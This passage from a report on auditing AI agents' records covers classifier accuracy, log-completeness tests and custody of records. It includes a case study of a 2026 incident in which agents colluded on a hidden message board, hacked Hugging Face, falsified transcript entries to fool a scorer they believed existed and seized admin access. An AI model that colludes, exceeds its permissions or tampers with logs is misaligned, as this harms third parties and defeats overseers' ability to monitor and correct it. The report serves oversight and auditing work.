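The most encouraging results come from checks of flagged transcripts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares AI agents on many tests, had people check 116 runs that a model had flagged in three of those tests. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 87%, 94% and 100%. The researchers reported precision because checking a flag in a long transcript is much easier than finding a case the model overlooked, so their results don't show how many cases it missed.

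Models can also do very well when the behaviour is easy to recognise. After some development, Dubois and colleagues' refusal classifier assigned 99% of 400 samples to the correct category out of four.

Questions about permission and confidentiality are harder. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memories, tested a model's judgments on 855 examples. The model caught 61 of 62 breaches of confidentiality but also raised 95 false alarms. It caught 55 of 64 unauthorised actions, which are closer to what an auditor of internal agents would look for, and raised 26 false alarms. Many of the errors came from the model flagging ordinary professional work as suspicious.

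Mohl and colleagues give the fullest picture, because they also had people check unflagged transcripts. They tested two models on four kinds of fault:

| Fault in the test | GPT-5.4: recall / false alarms | Claude Sonnet 4.6: recall / false alarms | Flag from either model: recall / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could get at the answer | 70% / 16% | 42% / 5% | 75% / 20% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% / 3% | 45% / 11% | 61% / 13% |
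| Agent could guess the answer | 93% / 14% | 44% / 6% | 93% / 17% |
| Broken tools | 74% / 11% | 17% / 8% | 78% / 17% |

Neither model was consistently better, so an auditor can't choose one on its general reputation. Combining them caught more faults of most kinds but always added false alarms. Some of the percentages rest on very few confirmed cases, and the 74% for broken tools could be anywhere from 42% to 100%. The human graders could also see the models' verdicts, which may have inflated the agreement.

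On ten million mostly clean transcripts, false-alarm rates of 3% to 16% would produce between 300,000 and 1.6 million false flags. The 0.1% rate in the earlier example is far lower than any in this table. Mohl and colleagues didn't try to maximize their classifiers' performance, and newer models would probably do better. An auditor should still measure the false-alarm rate on the company's own records before she promises to read every flag.

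Repeating a search with the same model doesn't show that its answers are right. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) compared how models and experts sorted transcripts by people's needs. One group of models agreed with the experts on 90.2% to 92.6% of transcripts and gave consistent answers over seven runs. Some other models made systematic mistakes, such as marking people who mentioned children as needing education. Such a model would probably repeat the mistake on every run.

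Some researchers set a minimum standard before they use a model's judgments. *τ-Multilingual* (2026), a test of voice assistants, requires precision and recall above 0.75, an F1 score above 0.80 and a kappa above 0.60. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, and kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. None of the classifiers in the table above would pass, since the best had an F1 score of 0.74. The strict classifier in the ten-million example would also fail because its precision is 0.8%, even though it reduces the reading a thousandfold. Such a standard makes sense when a study reports the model's answers as results, but for a first-stage search, an auditor should set a minimum for recall and accept low precision.

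A model has more chances to make errors in a long investigation. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's analysis agents made several errors that METR's staff didn't notice for some time. The auditor should read the original transcript behind any finding she plans to publish.

### Comparing the records with computing totals

No search can find a session that nobody recorded, and the hashes in Section 3 protect only what reached the log. To test whether the records are complete, the auditor needs evidence from outside the transcripts.

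A model uses chips whenever it writes anything, and companies track chip use for their own planning. Brundage and colleagues include the allocation of computing power in the information auditors should receive. The auditor can add up the tokens in the transcripts and compare the total with the count from the software that runs the models. If the software counted 3.9 trillion tokens in a month and the transcripts contain 3.7 trillion, the company has to explain the missing 200 billion, about 5% of the total.

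Some of the gap may have innocent causes. The software might count failed requests that it had to repeat, or drafts that no agent ever used. The company should list these causes and estimate how large a gap each would produce before it sees the comparison, because it is easy to invent explanations that fit a known gap.

Comparing totals also misses small omissions. One unrecorded agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 130 million tokens a month, or 0.003% of the total in this example. To find it, the auditor has to check individual jobs. Every job that loaded a model should have a transcript or an inventory entry explaining why there isn't one.

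Ideally, the second count comes from another company. A developer that rents chips receives invoices from its cloud provider, which has a financial incentive to bill for every hour. But chip-hours give only a rough estimate of tokens, because the same chip can generate far more text with a small model than with a large one. An auditor might be able to detect thousands of unrecorded agents from an invoice, but probably not a dozen.

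### Tracing events from a second source

Access logs, network logs and code repositories contain traces of what agents did. The auditor can pick agent actions from one of these sources and look for the matching transcripts.

If the auditor starts with a transcript and looks for its actions in the network log, she learns whether the transcript is accurate. To learn whether any transcripts are missing, she has to start with the network log and look for the matching transcripts. Financial auditors also check a company's stock in both directions. They pick items from the books and look for them in the warehouse to make sure the goods exist, then pick items in the warehouse and look for them in the books to make sure the books are complete.

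METR used this method in the Hugging Face investigation, when it tried to trace 100 random messages between agents back to the actions that produced them. If an auditor traces 100 random events and finds a transcript for every one, the rule of three implies that transcripts are missing for at most about 3% of such events. If she can't find transcripts for five of them, the true share of missing transcripts is probably between 2% and 11%. She should also check whether the five have anything in common. They might all come from one researcher's notebook, which would mean that the inventory omits a route.

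The test works only for events that the second source records. An agent that reads confidential files on its own machine and sends nothing elsewhere won't appear in the network log, so the auditor should draw events from several sources. If two clocks differ by a few minutes, or several agents share a credential, the auditor could also match an event to the wrong session and overlook a missing record.

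### Planting test events

The auditor can also create events herself. She gets permission from a senior manager but doesn't warn the people who run the logs. An engineer then starts an agent from a notebook and asks it to open a harmless decoy file and log in to a spare machine. The auditor writes down the time and the details.

A few days later, the auditor looks for the session she planted. If the transcript is missing, the recording failed. If the transcript is there but her classifier didn't flag the login, the search failed. If she plants 50 events and 45 appear in the records, the company probably captures between 78% and 97% of events like these.

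Real incidents may be harder to capture than planted ones, because the auditor can plant only what she has thought of and her examples may be more obvious. Mohl and colleagues created artificial faults to develop their classifiers because clear natural ones were scarce, but they left the artificial faults out of the final performance figures. An auditor should likewise report her results on planted events separately from her results on real ones.

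Staff who recognise a planted event could take special care to record it, so the auditor should vary the teams, times and routes. She should also give a third party a hash of her plan before she starts, so that she can later prove which events were hers and the company can't pass off a real incident as one of her tests.

The auditor could instead add invented transcripts to a copy of the records. This is cheaper and safer, but it tests only the search, because the invented transcripts never pass through the company's recording software.

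### Estimating the total from two incomplete logs

An auditor who has two logs of the same kind of event can use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how complete one of them is. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If 90% of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about 90% of the fish.

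Suppose the transcripts contain 900 logins to a certain group of machines in one month, and the machines' own access log contains 800. By comparing times and credentials, the auditor finds that 720 logins appear in both. The transcripts therefore contain 720 of the 800 logins in the access log, or 90%. If they contain the same share of all logins, the total is:

900 × 800 ÷ 720 = 1,000

The two logs together contain 980 different logins (900 + 800 − 720), so about 20 of the estimated 1,000 are in neither. If the method's assumptions hold, the estimated total is accurate to within about ten logins either way.

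The main assumption is that the logs are independent, meaning that a login missing from one log is no more likely than other logins to be missing from the second. Inside one company this is often false. Suppose there were really 1,500 logins, and 500 of them came from notebooks on a part of the network that neither log covers. The auditor would see the same counts of 900, 800 and 720, and would still estimate a total of 1,000.

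The estimate can be too low even if the logs don't share a complete blind spot. Suppose there are 1,000 logins. Half are routine, and each log records 95% of them. The other half are unusual, and each log records only 20%. Each log then contains 575 logins, about 471 appear in both, and the estimated total is about 702. The estimate is almost 300 too low because the logins that one log is likely to miss are also likely to be missing from the other.

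Dependence can also push the estimate up. If one log mainly covers office machines and the other mainly covers rented servers, fewer logins will appear in both. With 600 shared logins instead of 720, the formula gives 1,200. Poor matching also raises the estimate. If the auditor fails to recognise 5% of the 720 true matches, she will calculate about 1,053 logins and search for 53 that never happened.

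To test whether the records are complete, an auditor should compare logs that are likely to fail for different reasons. If the transcript and the tool-call log both depend on the harness, for example, it is better to compare the transcript with a cloud provider's connection log. A third log can show whether the first two tend to miss the same events, but it can't reveal events that all three missed.

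An agent that wants to hide its activity would try to avoid every log it knows about, which would make the estimate too low. Once the auditor has ruled out matching errors and logs that cover different machines, she should treat 1,000 as a minimum and list the routes that neither log covers.

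## A worked case: the 2026 audit of OpenAI's records after the Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers tried several of these methods on a real incident, using records that OpenAI had made, stored and selected.

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but many had impossible tasks, and on 8 July some began leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. According to METR, about 1,200 agents used this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. They soon had a way to produce the flags, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating.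 About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, mainly to look for clues about the scorer. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer never checked for cheating, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

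### The terms

OpenAI (2026) announced the outside assessment on 29 July, in an update to its first public statement about the attack. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. OpenAI then invited them back for 5–6 and 15–16 August, for six days in all. On 26 August they published a 91-page report and OpenAI published its own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

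The two sides agreed that the investigators could ask seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. Six of these resemble questions in METR's proposal of 28 July, described in Section 4. OpenAI asked for the one about the test.

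The investigators were not allowed to examine three other questions from that proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

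OpenAI also set the start and end dates. It told the investigators that agents first gained administrator rights over the package server on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts and Hugging Face's own account support the end date. Checking the start date was out of scope, and almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later.

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers but had no direct access to the company's infrastructure, so they had to request data and wait for staff to collect it. They also could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had encrypted and deactivated it after the attack, and said its own researchers could not use it either. Deactivating the model may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the kind of repeat runs described in Section 4.

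OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. The private version of the report had over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. Unlike the two researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring system that summer, the investigators could tell readers about redactions. They worked out agreed wording for the gaps and stated at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgment of what was important.

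### What the first transcripts left out

On their first visit, the investigators received about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them another 200 or so transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the board, which had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the security flaws the agents had used.

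This kind of search finds only agents that did what the searcher already had in mind. An agent that recruited others, handed out work or prepared tools might leave few of the expected signs. The search would still be a reasonable start for a company's own security team looking for evidence of a break-in.

On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but said they were willing to continue with the existing transcripts if the report clearly described the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue, saying that collecting everything would take substantial extra time.

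The investigators measured the gap on their second visit, using the tracing test from Section 5. Fifteen of the 100 randomly chosen messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three to an author. OpenAI later searched more carefully and traced six. Even with such a small sample, if the transcripts had covered 90% of the attack messages, the chance of tracing six or fewer would have been about three in a million.

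OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger set of about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of them and estimated the true share at about 30%, because the search would have missed some matches. So the investigators had spent two visits studying less than a third of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. OpenAI had selected ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address followed by the two letters with which agents began their messages. This rule is simple enough that an outsider can understand it and think of what it would miss.

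The wider set changed the report a good deal. On the third visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was an agent's name and not, as they had assumed, a stage in one of the agents' projects. It usually referred to the agent that had sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the cooperation was. Because the wider set covered nearly all the agents that wrote or read the messages, they could follow a request from one agent to another and see the result. They also discovered on the third visit that agents had falsified entries in the transcripts.

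### How complete the wider set was

The investigators repeated the tracing test on the full 1,300 transcripts, again with 100 random messages. They found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. For another six they found the agent that had probably written the message, or a script that sent it, but not the moment when it was sent. They could not trace the last one. (The detailed breakdown in the report adds up to 101, probably because it counts one message twice.)

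From this, METR concludes that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts capture only a bit over 90% of it. The difference is activity missing from transcripts the investigators had. Some transcripts stopped before the agent did, and others had gaps because the agent's machine had reset to an earlier state, which wiped the recent part of the record. With a sample of 100, the share captured could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

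In a separate calculation, the investigators estimated that the resets had erased 7.5% of running time, then lowered the estimate to 3–4%. The lower figure agrees well with the tracing test, but OpenAI redacted the reasons for the adjustment, so readers can't check it.

The test also depends on the board, because OpenAI selected the 1,196 transcripts for mentioning it and the investigators tested them against messages posted on it. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without visiting the board could be missing from both the transcripts and the messages. The investigators found agents exchanging files on outside services, though they believe such channels carried only a small minority of the relevant communication. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through the package server. The investigators thought this estimate plausible but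 did not examine it carefully.

OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so it could have removed an agent from both. There is no sign that it did, and the removal would have been hard to hide because other agents' transcripts would still have contained replies to the missing messages. It would have been much easier to hide the removal of an agent that read the board but never posted.

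### Missing times, false entries and a late copy

The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by checking the date on its computer, and estimated when the actions in between took place.

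They tested this by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimating each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so the large test is weak evidence of accuracy in the long stretches without any, where METR warns that an estimate could be hours off. The estimates are good enough to chart activity by hour but less useful for deciding which agent had an idea first. At least three agents seem to have falsified an entry before the agent whose method spread on the board, and the investigators can't tell whether the others ignored those three or the estimated times are wrong. The estimates would have been unnecessary if OpenAI had logged the time of each tool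 call.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, some entries did not match what the agent's machine had done. The agents were trying to fool a scorer they believed existed, and nearly all their reasoning about concealment concerned automated checks. But the investigators had to rely on the same transcripts the agents had altered. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise.

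The investigators argue that larger cases of tampering were unlikely. These tests fell far short of tampering that leaves no trace, and the investigators would have expected to see attempts of middling quality if agents had progressed from one to the other. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on a search by an AI model that missed several of the simple cases, including one by the agent that had started the board. The investigation's two main sources were the transcripts and the board. Network and access logs from machines that the agents did not control would have been a better check on a transcript than rereading it.

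Agents could probably have deleted or changed messages on the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by the 19th they had administrator rights over the machines that the package server ran on. In the transcripts, the investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and they think it unlikely that anyone altered the copy in a way that matters. But they had no transcripts from the days after 13 July, when the agents' powers were greatest. If OpenAI had been sending an hourly hash of the board to an outsider, as Section 3 recommends for logs, the investigators could have checked whether the messages of 13 July were still the same a week later. OpenAI could hardly have done this, though, because its security leaders did not know about the board.

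Agents had also been leaving each other messages on an older board on the package server since May. OpenAI told the investigators that it wiped these messages when it set up a fresh server on 6 July, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. But OpenAI writes in its technical report that it preserved the old server's storage when it took the server offline on 5 July. Both statements can be true if the new server started empty and OpenAI kept the old disk. In that case the older messages may still exist, and a later auditor should ask for them.

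### Reading the transcripts with a model from the incident

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three people could not read even a small part of them in six days. They used AI agents for most of the analysis. OpenAI provided $400,000 in free credits for this work, or roughly $300 per transcript, and METR accepted no other payment.

The model's rate limit mattered as much as the money. At the investigators' request, OpenAI had raised it tenfold by the third visit, to the 400 million tokens a minute used in Section 5. OpenAI also had to give the investigators a version without safety filters, because the filters made the model refuse to discuss hacking.

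Even so, the auditors ran out of time to read the analysis agents' output, which came to well over a thousand pages. They ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour, but had little or no time to use the results of three. One of those three looked for agents evading security checks, so the report relies on examples from an earlier version of that search, which covered only the 285 or so transcripts from the first two visits.

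GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this work, and about 5% of the agents involved in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the agents on the message board had approved the change.

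The investigators never caught the model lying in its analysis, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. They checked what they could by hand, but the excerpts were hard to understand without a lot of context, and they often had to accept the model's account. Section 5 suggested running another developer's open-weight model over part of the records. That model would also have made mistakes, but it probably wouldn't have had the same biases.

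### Answers to the seven questions

| Question | What the records support | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether a few ran on other models |
| What instructions did they have? | Nearly all started with an ExploitGym task and a rule to use only the intended flaw | Whether training in teamwork led them to treat other agents' requests as instructions |
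| What happened, and in what order? | The main board started on 8 July, agents shared Hugging Face credentials on the 10th, and the attack took off on the 11th | Why many agents stopped at the same moment early on the 12th |
| How did they reason? | Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task; a few thought of alerting a person, but none tried | How typical the published excerpts are, since a model picked out most of them |
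| Did they hide their actions? | Yes, mostly from the scorer and from automated security checks | Whether subtler falsified entries escaped notice |
| Did they work together? | Yes; of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in | How much the cooperation helped them and how much it distracted them |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes; impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for ways to cheat | How much their training contributed |

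The records are strongest as evidence of what the agents did together. More than a thousand transcripts and a separate copy of the messages agree on the main events, and no plausible amount of missing data would reduce the count of 700 attackers to a handful. The records are much weaker evidence of anything rare or well hidden, because the investigators depended on a model to find it.

Direct access might have settled, for example, what caused the sudden stop on 12 July. At about 1.30 a.m. (UTC), a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators of the attack. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack. The investigators suspect that an outside process shut the agents down, but they don't know what it was. With a log of which jobs ended and why, they could probably find out in minutes.

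### OpenAI's account of the rest

The public depends largely on OpenAI for information about everything outside the seven questions. The company's technical report describes its response candidly. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a makeshift message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the server, and responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the holes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the agents started their new message board.

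OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or its significance. But the responders in June had described the board, and another team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. An auditor would want to read the June ticket, find out who received it and ask why it went no further. The investigators were not allowed to assess any of this. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

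The days after 13 July are another gap in the audit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents turned back to the company's own network and, by 19 July, had full administrator access to a cluster of research machines. This was arguably the more alarming half of the incident, because those machines supported the environments in which OpenAI runs its agents. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, and says the events did not affect customer data. METR and Redwood did not examine the agents' access to these machines or the claim about customer data.

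OpenAI also offers an explanation of where the behaviour came from, a question it kept out of the investigation. It reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during the run, and that training rewarded them. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased. These findings are plausible and unflattering to the company. But OpenAI chose the training run, built the monitors that counted the behaviour, and published charts without the transcripts behind them.

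OpenAI's figures support the investigators' view of the test's effect. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198.

The two reports don't match in every detail. METR describes an agent that found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14, though they may be counting different things. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims, so the difference remains unexplained in both reports.

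### Objections and replies

Goyal and colleagues cite the case as evidence that auditors' powers remain unresolved even after a serious incident. They describe it as the only external investigation, and list its limits as the small team, the six days, the fixed questions, the missing model and OpenAI's right to redact. They note that the attack did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which covers a narrow class of incidents defined around death, injury and catastrophic risk. OpenAI could therefore have refused an outside investigation altogether, which let it set the terms.

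Other critics focused on the dates. By 7 July, agents had been passing messages for almost two months, and the model that led the attack had been in training during part of that time. An investigator who wants to know why the agents cooperated would start with records from May. Some critics thought METR and Redwood should have insisted on those records, or withdrawn publicly when they did not get them.

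The investigators call their answers preliminary, list the excluded topics near the start of the report, and do not claim to have found the cause. They were probably right not to withdraw. Withdrawing would have protested OpenAI's terms, but it would have left the public with only OpenAI's account, without a count of the falsified entries or such a detailed description of the cooperation. The critics are right about the dates, though, and nothing in the report makes up for the missing months.

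Critics also objected to the word "independent", which both OpenAI and the investigators use. OpenAI chose the period, collected the data, supplied the model that analysed it, edited the result and would decide whether to invite the same people next time. Air crash investigators, by contrast, take custody of the flight recorders. METR acknowledges that wanting developers to keep inviting outsiders influenced some of its decisions during drafting, but it stands by its conclusions. It also praises OpenAI for answering questions openly during a busy period, sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and letting outsiders in before the company had finished its own investigation.

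The history of the data supports both sides of the argument over who should hold the records. OpenAI reran a test that had embarrassed it, reported that the transcripts it had provided covered only about 30% of the attack messages, and then handed over four times as many. A company trying to hide something would not have done that. But each improvement depended on another invitation from OpenAI. In early August, OpenAI and the auditors were prepared to publish a report based on 285 transcripts, with a warning about gaps. If OpenAI had stopped there, the report would have missed most of the activity, and probably the falsified entries as well.

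## Choosing who holds the records

OpenAI alone held the evidence in the Hugging Face case, but other arrangements are possible. The table compares five arrangements by who can delete, read or leak the records and who can delay an auditor.

| Arrangement | Delete | Read | Delay | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Developer, possibly without a trace | Developer and anyone it lets in | Developer | Developer's staff, or a thief who breaks in |
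| Developer with an internal audit function | Developer; harder if the audit team keeps its own copy | Developer, including its audit team | Managers, unless the board overrules them | Same as above, plus the audit team |
| Developer with hashes lodged outside | Developer, but an auditor can detect it | Developer and anyone it lets in | Developer | Same as for the developer alone |
| Independent custodian with encrypted copies | Each can delete its own copy, so destroying everything takes both | Developer, and anyone with the key to the outside copy | Custodian or key holders | Developer; the outside copy leaks only if the key does too |
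| Regulator or auditor with readable copies | Each can delete its own copy | Developer and the outside holder | Developer, until it delivers the records | Developer or the outside holder |

The records also have to stay available if the developer refuses access, runs out of money or gets a new owner with no interest in keeping old transcripts.

### Leaving the records with the developer

If a developer holds all the records and refuses an auditor access, the auditor can rely only on her contract or on what a court or regulator can compel. She may not even be able to show that a particular record exists.

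If the developer goes bankrupt, the records last only as long as somebody pays to store them. By the estimates in Section 2, two years of basic text takes up about 380 terabytes and costs $7,600 a month to store. If the company stopped work and each day's text was still deleted after two years, storing the remaining text would cost about $91,000. A developer could deposit that amount in advance. Otherwise a bankruptcy trustee, whose job is to raise money for creditors, might cancel the storage or sell the transcripts as training data. The genetic-testing company 23andMe sold its customers' data along with the rest of its business after it went bankrupt in 2025.

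A buyer acquires the records and could delete them sooner. The access agreement should therefore bind any new owner to the same retention period and audit rights.

An internal audit function can help while the records stay where they are. Its staff check the company's controls and report to the board, not to the managers they are checking. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three ways to staff one:

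- An in-house team knows the company well and works inside its existing security, but outsiders may see its work as "marking one's own homework".
- An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but sensitive data has to leave the company or the audit has to do without it.
- A mixed team has an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and can keep the most sensitive material to herself.

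Gomez and colleagues prefer the mixed team because the company can change the balance later. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal auditing in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

Internal auditors need the logs as well as the policies. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident procedures on paper but left known security holes open. They count logs among the most sensitive information an auditor can see, and say that an auditor who can't see such material should offer only limited assurance.

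However, access to the logs doesn't protect them from deletion. The head of audit should therefore hold the separately administered copy that Section 3 recommends. The manager who wanted to remove the 15.40 logins would then have to persuade another department to help him.

She could also act quickly. Gomez and colleagues say that an unscheduled internal review can take six to eight weeks. At OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face began only two weeks after the first flagged activity on 27 June, so a review of that length would have finished too late to prevent it. But an audit team with its own copy could have suspended deletion on the first day.

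Internal audit is a good defence against a dishonest manager, but it works poorly when the whole company is dishonest. If managers refuse an outside auditor, the head of audit can take the dispute to the board. If the board also wants to hide something, she has no one else inside the company to appeal to. Her team would probably lose their jobs in a bankruptcy, and a new owner could replace her.

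If hashes of the logs are stored outside the company, as Section 3 describes, even a new owner couldn't alter its predecessor's logs undetected. But the developer could still refuse to hand over the logs, and text lost in a bankruptcy couldn't be recovered from the hashes.

### Brokers' records under Rule 17a-4

An independent custodian with its own copy could supply the missing text. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) Rule 17a-4 has addressed a similar problem in American securities regulation for decades. The rule, listed in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires brokers to keep their main ledgers for at least six years and their business communications for at least three. Electronic records must either be impossible to overwrite or have a log of changes from which someone could recreate the original.

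Several of its provisions deal with a firm that can't or won't produce its records:

- A named person must promise in writing to download any electronic record that the firm fails to produce. This can be a senior executive or someone unconnected with the firm.
- A company that stores records for a broker must normally promise to let the SEC examine them and to supply copies promptly.
- A cloud provider can make a weaker promise to help the SEC get access and not to obstruct it, provided the broker can reach the records without the provider's help. It must make the same promise about a trustee appointed to liquidate the broker.
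- A firm that leaves the business must keep its records for the rest of the required period.

A broker can't escape its own duties by hiring somebody else to store the files.

Until the SEC changed the rule in 2022, the named person had to be an outsider. Firms complained that this requirement "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats", according to the SEC's account in the Federal Register (2022), and the SEC proposed to give the job to a senior officer of the firm. NCC Group, a security company, objected that an outsider gives regulators an independent way to reach the records, which gives brokers a reason to cooperate from the start. The SEC let each firm choose between an outsider and a senior officer.

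That compromise would work badly for AI developers. If the company refused access, the named executive would have to risk their job to provide it. The SEC has other ways to put pressure on brokers, who can't legally trade without registration, but an AI developer doesn't need a licence to run a model on its own computers.

The cloud provision shows how outside storage differs from outside custody. Brokers told the SEC that providers often can't read the files they hold because the customer has encrypted them. The SEC replied that a provider can still block access. An AI developer that rents encrypted storage is in much the same position as those brokers. If the developer has the only key and can delete the files at any time, storing them with another company helps an auditor very little. SIFMA, a trade association for the securities industry, has since proposed that the SEC stop requiring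 such promises from third parties.

A custodian would also need documentation for the file format. The old rule let brokers leave their file formats and source code with an escrow agent, a third party who would keep them in case someone needed to read the records. FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022) notes that the SEC has removed this option, though brokers must still give regulators whatever they need to find and open a record. Escrow is worth reviving for AI transcripts, because a private format may be unreadable once the developer's engineers have left.

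The comparison with brokers fails in other ways. A trade normally also appears in the books of the customer, the other broker and the clearing house, so a regulator can check one copy against another. When an internal agent debugs code, no counterparty keeps a second record of the work. Brokers' rules also list the records an examiner should expect to find, and nobody has written such a list for internal agents. Even with these safeguards, a custodian can't protect records it never receives, and the SEC has brought many cases against firms whose staff discussed business in private messages that the firms never archived.

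The records are easy to transfer. Half a terabyte of text a day averages about 48 megabits a second, which a good home internet connection could handle. The contract should forbid early deletion at the developer's request, except for logged deletions for privacy. It must also cover what happens if the custodian fails or is sold, since a rival developer could buy it.

### Splitting the key

Someone other than the developer must be able to decrypt the outside copy. If the custodian alone has the key, it can read every transcript, and so can anyone who breaks into its systems. The parties can avoid this by splitting the key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the method in 1979.

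It works because two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 7. The software picks a random slope, say 5, and calculates three points on the line:

share = 7 + 5 × position

- The developer, at position 1, gets 12.
- The custodian, at position 2, gets 17.
- The court or regulator, at position 3, gets 22.

If the developer refuses access, the custodian and the court can combine their shares. The line rises by 22 − 17 = 5 at each step, so its value at position 0 is 17 − (2 × 5) = 7, which is the key. The custodian alone knows only that the line passes through 17 at position 2, and a line through that point could have any value at position 0. Real keys are much longer, and the software works with remainders after division by a large prime number so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

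| Who combines shares | Legitimate use | How they could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and custodian | Routine audit with the developer's consent | Replace the outside copy with an edited one |
| Custodian and court | Developer refuses access, has closed or has a hostile new owner | Read the developer's secrets without good reason |
| Developer and court | Custodian has lost its share | Open records without the custodian's knowledge |

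The lodged hashes would expose an edited copy but not secret reading, which is the main danger if the custodian and the court collude. Each should have to publish every use of its share, or at least report it to the developer's board. This won't stop determined conspirators, but it makes casual misuse harder to excuse.

Losing one share does no lasting harm. The other two parties rebuild the key, make three new shares with a different random slope and destroy the old ones. After that, a thief who has the lost share can't combine it with a new one. But if two shares are lost, nobody can read the outside copy again.

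Splitting the key among three parties protects against both loss and theft. Suppose each party has a 2% chance of losing its share in a given year. If these losses are independent, the chance that at least two parties lose theirs is about 0.12%, compared with a 2% chance of loss for a single holder. The same figures apply to theft if each share has a 2% chance of being stolen. The advantage shrinks if all three parties use the same software, because one fault could then affect every share.

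The software should use a new key every day. Otherwise, an investigator given the key to one afternoon's records could also read two years of transcripts. The developer has to encrypt the text before sending it out, so the outside copy, like the hashes, could be meaningless data. To check, the auditor should have the records from a few randomly chosen days decrypted every quarter.

A custodian can delete an encrypted file without the key, so a second storage company should hold another encrypted copy. Courts don't normally look after cryptographic keys, so a regulator would probably hold that share of the key, or an escrow agent that uses it only on a court's order.

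### Flight recorders and copies for investigators

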